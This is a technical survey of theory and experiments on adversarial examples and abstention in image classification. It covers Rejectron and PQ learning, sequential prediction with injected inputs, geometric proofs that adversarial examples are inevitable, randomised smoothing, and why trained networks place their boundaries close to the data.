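Rejectron, the algorithm in *Beyond Perturbations*, looks for alternative classifiers that the training data cannot rule out:

1. Train h on the labelled examples, and start by accepting every input.
2. Search the class for a function c that agrees with h on all training inputs and disagrees with it on as many of the accepted test inputs as possible.
3. If c and h disagree on more than a share ε of the test inputs, reject every input on which they disagree and go back to step 2. Otherwise, stop.

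Step 2 needs only an ordinary training procedure. The learner builds an artificial dataset that contains each training input n + 1 times with h's label, and each accepted test input once with the opposite of h's label. Any function that fits this dataset as well as possible agrees with h on every training input, because one disagreement there would add n + 1 errors, while the test inputs can add at most n in total.

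Suppose there are 100 training inputs on a line, all negative, and 100 test inputs, and ε is 0.05. The classifier h labels everything negative. Thirty test inputs lie in one gap between neighbouring training inputs, ten lie beyond the largest training input, and the other 60 are spread out, with at most four in any gap. In the first round, c is an interval that covers the 30 inputs in the first gap, so it disagrees with h on 30% of the test inputs, and Rejectron rejects that gap. In the second round, c covers the ten inputs beyond the largest training input, and Rejectron rejects that region too. In the third, no interval that avoids the training inputs contains more than 4% of the test inputs, which is below ε, so Rejectron stops. If the true interval lies in one of the remaining gaps, h makes at most four errors. The 40 rejected inputs may all have been negative, as h predicted, but the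 training data do not rule out that some were positive.

The same reasoning works for any class. The true rule f agrees with h on every training input, so f was a candidate for c in the last round. No candidate in that round disagreed with h on more than a share ε of the test inputs, so h is wrong on at most a share ε of them.

Rejections of ordinary inputs are rare because Rejectron never rejects a training input. Each round removes more than a share ε of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds, and the accepted region depends on only a limited number of functions from the class. If a region that simple contains all n training inputs, it misses at most a share of about d/(εn) of the inputs drawn from P, again ignoring logarithms. Lowering ε reduces errors but allows more rejections, and the bounds on errors and rejections are equal when ε is about √(d/n).

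### An attacker who has seen the classifier

In PQ learning, whoever chooses Q knows f, P and the learning algorithm, but not the trained classifier h. A second version of the theorem, which Goldwasser and colleagues call transductive, allows a white-box attacker. The learner trains h, and n ordinary test inputs are drawn from P. The attacker knows h, f, the training inputs and the ordinary test inputs, and can replace any number of the test inputs with any others. The learner decides what to reject only after these replacements. Rejectron uses no randomness, so the attacker can work out what it will reject for any given batch.

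With probability at least 1 − δ, no choice of replacements brings the errors above a share ε* of the batch, or the rejections above a share ε* of the ordinary test inputs, where

ε* = √((2d/n) log₂ 2n) + (1/n) log₂(1/δ).

An attacker therefore can't make the classifier reject many ordinary inputs by submitting many strange ones. But the limit on errors applies to the whole batch. For intervals, with n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, ε* is about 7.6%, which allows 760 errors, so the theorem offers little protection against an attacker who needs only one error.

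### A slower rate than ordinary learning

A bound of order √(d/n) is much weaker than the d/n bound of ordinary learning. For intervals, getting the bound down to 1% requires about 830,000 training examples and as many test inputs, compared with about 5,800 examples under a standard formula for inputs from P.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that PQ learning cannot do better in general. For every d, there exist a class of VC dimension d and distributions P and Q such that, for any learner, some f in the class makes the expected rejection rate on P plus the expected error rate on Q at least a constant times √(d/n). This holds even if the learner has unlimited unlabelled inputs from Q. In the white-box version, both the number of training examples and the number of test inputs must be at least of order d/ε².

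Kalai and Kanade recover the faster rate by changing the goal. Each abstention adds a fixed loss α, each error adds a loss of 1, and the learner tries to minimise the average loss on the test batch. Their method chooses the abstentions that minimise the worst-case loss over all functions that fit the training labels. Against the same white-box attacker, the loss is at most α times the share of inputs that the attacker replaced, plus a term of order d/n. A learner that knew exactly which inputs were replacements and abstained on those would have about the same loss. The lower bound doesn't apply because this goal doesn't separately limit how often the learner rejects inputs from P.

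All these results assume that some function in the class makes no errors. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if the best function errs on a share η of inputs from each distribution, no learner can guarantee that both its error rate and its rejection rate are below √(η/8). This limit is 5% when η is 2%, and it rises with η, so abstention works least well on problems that are already hard to learn.

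### Computing time

Rejectron relies on an oracle, a procedure that always finds the function in the class with the fewest errors on any dataset. Finding that function is NP-hard for many simple classes. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) removes the need for an oracle in some cases by restricting P. Its main example is halfspaces, the rules a linear classifier can express. If the training inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution in p dimensions, its algorithm PQ-learns halfspaces in time p^O(log 1/ε), where earlier methods took time exponential in a power of p. The algorithm rejects regions where some polynomial takes large values far more often on the test inputs than it would under a Gaussian. Q can be anything, but the Gaussian assumption about P is far from true of images. Even with a constant of 1 in the exponent,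 the algorithm would take about 10¹⁶ steps for 3,072 dimensions and an ε of 1%.

In testable learning with distribution shift (TDS learning), the learner has a simpler task. It either rejects the entire test set or accepts it and labels everything. If it accepts, its error rate on Q must be at most ε, and it must accept if P and Q are identical. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves that TDS learning is nonetheless no easier than PQ learning when P is unrestricted. The proof turns any TDS learner with failure probability at most 0.01 into a PQ learner for the same class whose error and rejection rates are both O(ε). The PQ learner's running time is the TDS learner's running time multiplied by a polynomial in 1/ε, log(1/δ) and the number of samples the TDS learner uses. Earlier work had shown that TDS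 learning is no harder than PQ learning.

The construction converts the TDS learner's decision to accept or reject a whole test set into decisions about single inputs. Suppose the learner tends to accept a set of m inputs from P and reject a set of m inputs from Q. If the inputs from P are replaced one at a time by inputs from Q, the probability of acceptance drops by at least about 1/m at some step. Running the learner with a new input in the position changed at that step gives a test, slightly better than guessing, of whether the new input came from P or Q. Klivans and colleagues combine many such tests to divide the input space into regions. The PQ learner rejects regions that contain almost only inputs from Q and uses the TDS learner's labels where that learner accepts.

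TDS learning of halfspaces, with no assumption about P, is therefore at least as hard as some long-standing open problems that researchers expect have no polynomial-time algorithm. But Klivans and colleagues prove that halfspaces become PQ-learnable in polynomial time, for any P and Q, if the learner can ask for the true label of any point before it sees the test inputs. The learner then doesn't need the test inputs to decide what to reject. A single query at (0.99, −0.1) would show whether sign(x) or sign(x + 10y) is right. For images, however, most queries would be random static, which has no true label.

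### Inputs injected one at a time

Many systems have to respond to each input as it arrives. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) study this setting over T rounds in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*. In each round, the attacker either injects an input of their choice or lets a clean one be drawn from P, and must decide before seeing the draw. The learner doesn't know which inputs are clean. It gives a label or abstains, and then sees the true label. Every wrong label counts as a mistake, but an abstention counts against the learner only if the input was clean. The attacker cannot falsify labels, which always follow some f in the known class.

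Without abstention, the attacker can cause endless mistakes even in a class of VC dimension 1. Suppose numbers above an unknown threshold between 0 and 1 are labeled positive and the rest negative. There is always a gap between the largest number known to be labeled negative and the smallest known to be labeled positive, and the attacker can keep submitting numbers from that gap. Goel and colleagues prove that if the learner can abstain and knows P, its mistakes and its abstentions on clean inputs total at most order d² log T, however many inputs the attacker injects.

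*Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) improves this result. For any β > 0, its learner makes at most d·ln(1 + β)/ln(4/3) mistakes and, in expectation, at most 2T/β clean abstentions. With d = 10 and β = T = 1,000,000 rounds, the learner makes at most 480 mistakes and, on average, at most two clean abstentions. These bounds hold even if the attacker adapts to everything that has happened so far.

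Their learner tracks the functions that its past mistakes haven't ruled out and scores how much uncertainty they leave about clean inputs. For each new input, it computes the score that each label would leave. If both would be more than three quarters of the current score, it abstains. Otherwise it predicts the label that would leave the higher score, so a mistake cuts the score by at least a quarter, which can happen only a limited number of times. In the threshold example, the learner abstains only when a clean input has a probability below 1/β of falling in the gap, so it almost never abstains on clean inputs, however many numbers from the gap the attacker submits.

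If the learner doesn't know P, it has to trade mistakes against abstentions. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gave the first guarantee for every class of finite VC dimension, against an oblivious attacker, who fixes all injected inputs in advance. Blanchard and colleagues then found the best possible trade-off for that case. In the table, α can be any number in [0, 1).

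| Does the learner know P? | Attacker | Mistakes | Expected clean abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Adaptive | O(d log T) | at most 2 |
| No | Oblivious | O(T^α) | O(d·T^(1−α)) |
| No, linear classifiers in p dimensions | Adaptive | O(T^α + p⁵ log⁵ T) | O(p⁵·T^(1−α) log⁵ T) |

A matching lower bound shows that no learner can improve on the second row by more than a constant factor. For any whole number A from 1 to T/32, there is a class of VC dimension d for which some oblivious attacker forces every learner to make either more than A expected clean abstentions or at least min(dT/A, T)/1024 expected mistakes. The attacker presents many similar blocks of inputs, only one of which is clean. The learner can't tell which, so it can't save its predictions for the block where abstentions count. The third row's guarantee is of little use for images, since p⁵ is about 3 × 10¹⁷ when p is 3,072.

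These learners don't need to see the test inputs in advance because they receive true labels as they go, which prevents an attacker from exploiting the same error indefinitely. Blanchard and colleagues show that a learner can do without the true label when it abstains, as long as it receives the label after each prediction. Their motivating example is a processor that predicts which branch a program will take and can check the prediction soon afterward. An image classifier usually doesn't receive the true label after it makes a prediction.

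### From handwritten letters to deep networks

Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified, one-round form of URejectron, a variant of Rejectron that ignores labels when deciding what to reject, on images of eight lowercase letters. They trained a classifier on 56,000 images, then trained a discriminator to tell training inputs from test inputs, and rejected any input that looked clearly like a test input. In one test, half of the 48,000 inputs were ordinary lowercase letters and half were capitals. In another, the attacker found one misclassified image of each letter and submitted 3,000 copies of it, each with one pixel slightly changed.

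In both tests, with a suitable threshold, the method rejected few ordinary letters and made few errors on the inputs it accepted. SelectiveNet, a network that learns to abstain without seeing the test inputs, had an error rate of 0.8% in the test with capitals but 77% in the test with repeated errors. This illustrates why the learner needs the unlabelled inputs. But the repetition attack was easy to detect, because the discriminator only had to recognise near-copies of eight images.

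The full theorem is hard to apply to deep networks. Kalai and Kanade note that developers can replace the oracle with neural networks, but without theoretical guarantees. If training fails to find a function that disagrees with h on many test inputs, Rejectron stops too early, and its limit on errors no longer holds.

With a perfect oracle, Rejectron would reject every image in a typical batch, including the ordinary ones. Large networks can usually fit even random labels, so some network would agree with h on every training image and disagree with it on every test image. Correspondingly, the √(d/n) in the formula is above 1 whenever the VC dimension d exceeds the number of examples n. A smaller class would avoid the problem, but nobody knows a small class that contains the true rule for recognising photographs.

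A discriminator avoids both difficulties by giving up the guarantee, as do practical detectors of unfamiliar inputs that check one input at a time. *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Transductive Learning* (2021) tested URejectron on deep networks with small changes to images. It worked as expected against images made by projected gradient descent on another model. But a different attack method, also run on another model, produced images that looked almost the same as clean ones, passed the discriminator and caused many errors. In a similar set-up in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction* (2021), the classifier alone had a robust accuracy of 3.66% against projected gradient descent and 0% against the second method, so almost every attacked image that passes the discriminator becomes an error. An attacker who knows both the classifier and the discriminator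 can also target them together. The attack in *Two Heads are Actually Better than One* (2023) searches for a change that flips the classifier's label and makes the discriminator classify the image as a training input.

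## Proofs from high-dimensional geometry, and whether real data fit them

Learning theory limits how often a classifier errs, but not how far its errors lie from ordinary inputs. In high-dimensional spaces, a classifier that errs on few random inputs can still have errors close to nearly all of them. In 2018 and 2019, several groups used this fact to argue that adversarial examples are hard or impossible to avoid. Whether their proofs apply to photographs depends on how much of the input space photographs fill.

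### From errors in noise to a nearby error

If we add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of the n coordinates of a correctly classified image x₀, the squared length of the noise is a sum of n terms that average σ². The noisy image therefore lies about σ√n from x₀, and this distance barely varies. For CIFAR-10, where n = 3,072, noise with σ = 0.1 has a typical length of 5.54, with a standard deviation of only 0.07. But along any fixed direction, the noise is a one-dimensional Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1, regardless of n.

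Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, use this to calculate how close an error must be if the boundary is flat. They assume that noise doesn't change an image's correct label, so the error set is the half-space beyond the boundary. If the boundary is at distance d from x₀, a noisy image is an error exactly when the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary exceeds d. The error rate in noise is therefore μ = Φ(−d/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below t. Solving for d gives

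d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ).

Suppose a classifier mislabels 1% of noisy images at σ = 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, an error lies 0.23 from the clean image. A typical noisy image is 24 times as far away, at 5.54. In three dimensions, the same noise would have a typical length of about 0.17, which is less than the distance to the error. Adding dimensions makes the noise much longer but doesn't change the distance to the error.

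The nearest error moves away only slowly as the error rate under noise falls. With noise of σ = 0.1, an error rate of one in a billion still implies an error at a distance of 0.6. Ford and colleagues calculate that with very strong noise (σ = 0.6), the error rate would have to be below 10⁻¹⁵ to keep errors more than 5 units away.

Neural networks have curved boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested how well the formula describes them. Their networks included CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models trained normally or on noisy images, and a CIFAR-10 model trained on adversarial examples. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network mislabelled 1% of noisy copies, then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the formula's prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors further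 away than predicted.

The fit is looser for single images. For one ImageNet panda, the network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.08 as a miniature poodle. The formula predicted the nearest poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. But an attack that accepted any wrong label found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance.

These results explain adversarial examples more simply than the idea that errors are scattered among correctly classified inputs like the rational numbers among the reals. Photographs with so much added noise almost never occur under P, so a network can be very accurate on ordinary test images and still misclassify 1% of noisy ones. If its decision boundary is roughly flat at that scale, that 1% error rate implies that some misclassified image lies close to the clean one.

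This relation does not always hold. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, resists small l-infinity changes but classifies noisy images poorly. With noise at σ = 0.3, its accuracy was 78.2%, against 96.9% for an ordinary network. Earlier work had found that this network learned to apply a threshold to its input, which removes small changes to a pixel but not large ones.

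### The isoperimetric inequality

For images that already contain noise, a theorem makes it unnecessary to assume a flat boundary. Let E be any set with probability μ under Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality states that the points within distance ε of E have a total probability of at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ).

The two are equal when E is a half-space, so of all sets with the same probability, half-spaces have the least probability within ε of them. If μ is below one half, setting ε to −σΦ⁻¹(μ) makes the expression equal to Φ(0), which is one half. At least half of all noisy images therefore lie within that distance of an error, whatever the shape of the error set.

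Ford and colleagues tested five trained networks against this limit, using 1,000 noisy copies of each test image. The median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error they could find was close to the largest value the theorem allows. Such networks can't become much more robust on noisy images unless they also misclassify fewer of them. Several published defences that only made gradients uninformative did not improve accuracy on noisy images.

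The theorem doesn't limit how far the clean image x₀ can be from the nearest error. Suppose a classifier is right about everything within 5.71 of x₀ and wrong about everything else. With σ = 0.1, about 1% of noisy images are errors, and a typical noisy image is only 0.16 from an error, within the theorem's limit of 0.23. But x₀ is 5.71 from the nearest error. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) makes this objection to geometric proofs in general. Most of the volume of a high-dimensional region is near its surface, but natural images might all be near the centre.

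### The same formula as a guarantee

Randomised smoothing, the method of *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), turns the half-space formula into a guarantee of robustness. It replaces a classifier with a vote: the smoothed classifier gives an image the label that the original classifier gives most often to noisy copies of it. If that label has probability p, no change with an l2 norm below

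σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the outcome of the vote. Moving the image moves the centre of the noise, which lowers the probability of the winning label. For a given p, the drop is largest when the inputs with that label form a half-space. Even then, after a move of length r, the probability is still Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which is above one half as long as r is below the guaranteed radius.

With p = 0.99 and σ = 0.1, the radius is again 0.23. This is the distance to an error for the original classifier if its boundary is flat. No attack within that distance can succeed against the smoothed classifier, whatever the shape of the original boundary, but the original classifier may still have errors much closer to the image.

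In practice, developers have to estimate p from a finite number of noisy copies. If 100,000 copies all get the same label, developers can be 99.9% confident only that p is at least 0.99993, which limits the radius to about 3.8σ. Stronger noise increases σ but usually lowers p. Ford and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on noisy images and tested each at the noise level used in its training. Accuracy was 94.8% at σ = 0.025, 77.5% at σ = 0.15 and 62.2% at σ = 0.25.

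### Three proofs that adversarial examples are inevitable

The isoperimetric inequality for noise concerns the region around one image. Three papers from 2018 apply similar inequalities to the whole data distribution. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trace this approach to work on data lying on two concentric spheres.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that every image is the output g(z) of a generator g, whose input z is a list of d independent Gaussian numbers. They also assume that g is smooth. In the simplest case, moving z by a distance r moves the image by at most Lr, for some constant L. Any classifier of images then divides the space of z into regions, and the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality applies there. If no class has more than half the probability, the share of images whose label changes within a distance η is at least

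1 − √(π/2) · e^(−η²/(2L²)).

For η = 2L, this is about 83%. If L = 1 and the generator is scaled so that a typical image has the same length as a typical z (about √d), a change of length 2 is 20% of the image's length for d = 100 and 2% for d = 10,000.

The changed image in this proof is another output of the generator, so the attacker does not have to leave the data distribution. The proof also uses the prediction-change definition, so it applies to a perfect classifier and to people. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if human vision resists small changes, no smooth generator with very large d can describe natural images.

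They compared their limit with trained networks on images from a generator (d = 100) trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives the length of the change that was enough for a quarter of the images, as a percentage of the typical image length.

| CIFAR-10 classifier | Changed image must be a generator output | Any change allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical limit for any classifier | 10% | 10% |
| VGG | 0.48% | 0.023% |
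| Wide ResNet | 0.59% | 0.020% |
| Wide ResNet, adversarially trained | 0.83% | 0.20% |

The theorem allows a classifier to be hundreds of times more robust than the two ordinary networks, so it explains little of their vulnerability. Fawzi and colleagues also prove that the gap between the two columns need not exceed a factor of two, because a classifier can first replace each input with the nearest generator output and then label that output. The gap was a factor of 21 to 30 for the ordinary networks and about 4 for the adversarially trained one, so the networks were much easier to attack with inputs the generator could not produce. This comparison depends on one generator, whose outputs only approximate real photographs.

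Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, assume concentration of measure directly. Let α(b) be the largest share of inputs that can lie more than a distance b from a set of probability one half or more. In a concentrated distribution, α(b) falls quickly as b grows. They prove that if a classifier's error rate is above α(b), more than half of all inputs lie within b of a misclassified input.

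The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the inputs further than b from every error had a probability of at least one half. All but a share α(b) of inputs would then lie within b of this group. The error set has a probability above α(b), so at least one error would lie within b of the group, which contradicts the group's definition. More than half of all inputs therefore lie within b of an error. Applying the definition of concentration again, this time to those inputs, extends the result to nearly all inputs.

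Distributions with independent coordinates are concentrated when distance is the number of coordinates changed. If 1% of inputs are errors, a standard inequality implies that an attacker can turn 99% of inputs into errors by changing at most about 3.03√n coordinates, which is 168 out of 3,072 or 1,178 out of 150,528. Even with an error rate of one in a billion, changing 279 coordinates out of 3,072 is enough. In this theorem, too, the attacker can restrict themselves to errors that the distribution itself produces. But the theorem doesn't apply to a classifier with no such errors, and it assumes independent pixel values, which produce images that look like static. Mahloujifar and colleagues leave open whether the distribution of natural images is concentrated.

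Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, cover perfect classifiers as well. Their inputs lie in the unit cube, where each of n coordinates is between 0 and 1. They assume that the probability density of class c is never above some number U, and that the classifier gives the label c to at most half of the cube's volume. Then a random input from class c is either misclassified or within an l2 distance ε of a different label, with a probability of at least

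1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε).

(The published theorem has 2π instead of π in the exponent, a misprint that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues corrected.)

The proof starts from the fact that at least half of the cube has a label other than c. An isoperimetric inequality for the cube then shows that all but a fraction e^(−πε²)/(2πε) of its volume lies within ε of that region. Safe inputs must lie in the remaining volume, and since the density is at most U, their probability is at most U times that fraction.

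If class c is spread evenly over the cube, U is 1, and at least 99.3% of its inputs are misclassified or within a distance of 1 of another label. This distance is small compared with the cube's diagonal, which is 55 for n = 3,072. But the result is very sensitive to U. If the inputs of class c use only half the range of each coordinate, they fill a fraction 2⁻³⁰⁷² of the cube, so U is at least 2³⁰⁷², and the bound is below zero until ε reaches 26. If all classes filled the same smaller cube, one could enlarge it to full size and apply the theorem again, so the a class's size matters only relative to the region the classes share. The theorem also gives no guarantee for the usual l-infinity limit of 8/255, where the bound is negative even for U = 1.

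Shafahi and colleagues warn that more dimensions don't necessarily make a classification problem less robust. They consider enlarging MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels. This multiplies the number of dimensions by b², but they prove that the l2 change needed to defeat every possible classifier grows by a factor of exactly b, as does the l2 norm of the images. U increases just enough to cancel the effect of the extra dimensions. Ordinary networks still became more vulnerable on the enlarged digits, which Shafahi and colleagues attribute to training. For adversarially trained networks, the required change doubled each time the image width doubled, as the theory predicts.

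Shafahi and colleagues also compared networks trained on 56-by-56 MNIST digits, which have 3,136 dimensions, with networks trained on CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072. The CIFAR-10 networks were far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. The researchers suggest that CIFAR-10 classes are more varied and so have a lower U.

### When a robust classifier exists

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) show in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* what a distribution must be like for a robust classifier to exist. They scale the data to fit inside a ball of radius 1. If a classifier labels a share 1 − δ of inputs correctly even after any l2 change of up to ε, then at least one class must be localized. This means that a set with a volume of at most C·e^(−εn) contains a share 1 − δ of that class's inputs, where n is the input dimension and C is the volume of the region the classifier assigns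 to that class.

This is because a safe input must lie at least ε inside the region with its label, and very little of a high-dimensional region's volume is that far from the boundary. Shrinking a ball in 3,072 dimensions from radius 1 to radius 0.99 leaves about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of its volume.

Two classes could be localized on the same tiny set, so Pal and colleagues also require separation. Each class k must have a set S_k that contains a fraction 1 − δ of its inputs, and at most a fraction γ of the class's inputs may lie within 2ε of the other classes' sets. A classifier can then label everything within ε of S_k as k, except where these regions overlap, and it fails on at most a fraction δ + γ of inputs under changes of up to ε. This proves that such a classifier exists but doesn't give a general way to find it.

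One of their examples shows how the inevitability proofs can fail to apply to localized data. All inputs lie on the surface of a high-dimensional sphere of radius 1. The first class lies within 0.1 of a point P, with distances from P spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. The second class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. The density of the first class is infinite at P, so a bound that depends on the maximum density gives no information. Yet a flat boundary around the first class works well. If the two classes are equally common, changes of up to 0.01 affect only the 10% of the first class nearest the boundary and almost none of the second, or about 5% of all inputs.

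Pal and colleagues also built a classifier for data near a few low-dimensional flat surfaces, one for each class. It expresses each input as a combination of a few training examples and takes the majority label among them. Changes to the input that don't affect which examples it uses can't affect the label, and some of these changes are large. On MNIST images scaled to length 1, randomised smoothing guaranteed fewer than 10% of labels for changes longer than about 0.06, which is worse than guessing. The new classifier withstood much longer changes, but only in directions its guarantee covered. It assumes that clean training data lie exactly on the flat surfaces, which may not be true of photographs.

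### Class volumes at different resolutions

To apply any of these theorems to photographs, researchers need to know how photographs are distributed in the input space. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues cite three studies from 2019 to 2022 that estimated the concentration of MNIST and CIFAR-10. All three used small images, and none examined how concentration changes when the same pictures have more pixels.

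In June 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues reported such an experiment. They used photographs of vegetable seeds (VegSeed), photographs of food (Food-30) and pictures from ten AI image generators (ResynthDB), where the task is to identify the generator. They reduced the large originals to squares with sides of 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels. For each dataset and size, they trained four kinds of network, once with no defence and once each with JPEG compression, noise removal and adversarial training, making 192 networks in all.

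They estimated each class's volume by fitting a box around its images, aligned with the directions in which the images vary most. For Food-30, the geometric mean of the box's side lengths was about 0.44 for 32-pixel images and 0.10 for 96-pixel images, compared with 1 for the whole cube. The 32-pixel images have 3,072 dimensions, so a mean side of 0.44 corresponds to a volume of about 10⁻¹¹⁰⁰. The other two datasets showed the same trend. Each class also occupied only a tiny part of the box around its whole dataset, and that part shrank as resolution increased.

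With volumes this small, the density bound U is so large that the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues gives no useful guarantee. For 32-pixel Food-30 images, the theorem's lower bound on the probability of an adversarial example stays below zero until the typical change per colour value reaches about half the full range. The attacks in the experiment needed changes of around 2% at most.

The volume estimates are rough. A 96×96 RGB image has 27,648 dimensions, but Food-30 has only 500 images per class, and a box around so few points has zero volume. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore created at least 30,000 images per class by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing the originals. They describe this as a numerical device, not a faithful sample of the class. New photographs could easily fall outside a box based on 500 originals, so the estimate may be too small. The box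 also includes many points that are nothing like the images in it, which makes the estimate too large.

However, the images are so far from meeting the theorem's requirement that better estimates are unlikely to make it apply. The theorem would cover the changes that defeated the most robust 64-pixel Food-30 network only if some class had a box with an average side above 0.998. The measured average for these images was about 0.22.

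This doesn't show that a robust classifier exists for these images. Pal and colleagues give localization only as a necessary condition. Their sufficient condition requires the classes to be separated well enough, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider generally intractable to check for real images.

### Does the boundary get closer?

In the same experiment, attacks needed less distortion per pixel at higher resolutions. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured distortion as mean squared error, the average of the squared changes to all colour values, and recorded the level at which attacks succeeded on 90% of correctly classified images. For the most robust network at each resolution, this level fell by a factor of about 6 on Food-30, 15 on VegSeed and more than 20 on ResynthDB as the image sides grew from 64 to 400 pixels.

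A larger image has more pixels to change, so a smaller change per pixel doesn't necessarily mean a closer boundary. The l2 distance is √(n × mean squared error), where n is three times the number of pixels. The table converts the results for an adversarially trained ResNet50 on Food-30 to l2 distances.

| Image side in pixels | Mean squared error | Typical change per colour value, out of 255 | l2 distance |
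|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3.16 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.5 | 1.97 |
| 128 | 1.49 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.1 | 2.71 |
| 256 | 8.65 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.4 | 4.12 |
| 400 | 5.68 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.9 | 5.22 |

For this network, the boundary gets further away in l2 distance while the change to each pixel gets smaller. The same is true of all 16 combinations of network and defence on Food-30 when the smallest and largest images are compared. On ResynthDB, the distance grew for eight combinations, shrank for seven and stayed the same for one. For an undefended ResNet50, it fell from 0.29 to 0.16. Identifying an image's generator may depend on faint traces that a small change can erase. All these distances are upper bounds on the true ones.

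Forcing a particular wrong label took more distortion than forcing any wrong label, but not much more. On Food-30, the average mean squared error was 3.6 times as high for a chosen label at 64 pixels and 2.6 times as high at 400. In l2 distance, those ratios are 1.9 and 1.6. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues prove that this extra distortion becomes negligible as the number of dimensions grows, but their proof assumes the same limit on density that their measurements undermine. On ResynthDB, however, the ratio of mean squared errors was slightly higher at 400 pixels than at 64.

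They leave open whether higher resolution makes attacks easier because of geometry, the data or the design of neural networks. Shafahi and colleagues' proof about enlarged digits suggests a partial answer. Averaging each 4-by-4 block of pixels turns a 256-pixel image into a 64-pixel one and divides the l2 length of any change by at least 4. If the 64-pixel network in the table really has a margin of 1.97 on a given image, then shrinking the 256-pixel version and passing it to that network gives a margin of at least 7.9. The network trained directly on 256-pixel images had a margin of only about 4.1. The comparison is approximate, because shrinking images usually reduces accuracy somewhat and the experiment resized them slightly differently. But a more robust classifier apparently existed for most of the larger images, and training didn't produce it.

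## Why trained networks place boundaries close to the data

Trained networks usually place their decision boundaries much closer to the data than geometry requires, partly because of how training shapes those boundaries in regions with no training data.

### Tilted boundaries and overfitting

Tilting sign(x) into sign(x + 10y) changes no predictions on data with y = 0, but that doesn't explain why training would produce the tilt. Tanay and Griffin studied when training tilts linear classifiers. They compared each classifier with the nearest-centroid classifier, which gives an input the label of the class whose average is closer. The tilt is the angle between the two classifiers' weight vectors. If the boundary passes midway between the class averages, its distance from each average is proportional to the cosine of this angle.

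"A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples" reports results for linear support vector machines trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s at seven levels of regularisation, a penalty on large weights. The boundary was tilted about 4 degrees from the nearest-centroid boundary at the strongest level and 83 degrees at the weakest. At 83 degrees, it was about an eighth as far from the class averages as the nearest-centroid boundary. Test error was lowest at an intermediate level. With weaker regularisation, training error approached zero while test error rose, and the weights grew in directions where the images vary little, because the classifier was using chance differences in those directions to fit the last few training images.

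A simpler experiment used images whose left half was static and whose right half was all black or all white. The classifier learned to ignore the left half, and moving an image to the boundary turned its right half grey, as a person would expect. Tanay and Griffin then replaced 5% of the images with pure static. With regularisation, the classifier tilted by only 3 degrees. Without it, the classifier fitted every static image, tilted by 87 degrees and became vulnerable to barely visible changes. An unregularised support vector machine maximises the smallest distance between the boundary and any training image, so a few odd images can bring the boundary close to all the others.

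Regularisation stopped working when it no longer acted on pixel values. After a standard preprocessing step that gives the data equal variance in every direction, a classifier with 1.5% test error changed its labels in response to pixel changes of around 10⁻¹⁸. Tanay and Griffin suggest that deep networks overfit through a curved version of tilting, but their analysis covers only linear classifiers. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training works by removing the tilt.

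### The best boundary and the cost of covering a tube

For data on curved manifolds, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell define the best possible boundary as the decision axis, the set of points whose nearest points on the data manifold belong to at least two classes. Let r be the shortest distance from the data manifold to the decision axis. A classifier that uses this axis as its boundary is correct at every point less than r from the manifold.

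A network may need to be larger to come close to this boundary. A boundary made of straight segments needs at least three of them to separate two concentric circles with radii 1 and 3. It needs at least eight to stay 0.9 away from both circles, and at least 23 to stay 0.99 away. For spheres in high dimensions, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that the number of flat pieces needed can grow exponentially with the dimension.

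The training data also limit robustness, because adversarial training aims to make a classifier correct in a ball around each training input. If it achieves only that, the balls must cover the whole tube around the manifold to guarantee robustness. In high codimension, nearly all of the tube's volume is close to its surface. A ball centred on the manifold with the same radius as the tube reaches that surface only in directions perpendicular to the manifold at the ball's centre, so it covers very little of the tube's volume.

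A grid of 225 training points is enough to put every point of a 20-by-20 square within distance 1 of a training point. But in 3,072 dimensions, covering all the points within distance 1 of the square takes at least 196,000 balls of radius 1, by Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's formula. If the data instead fill a 20-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, the minimum is about 8 × 10²⁶ balls.

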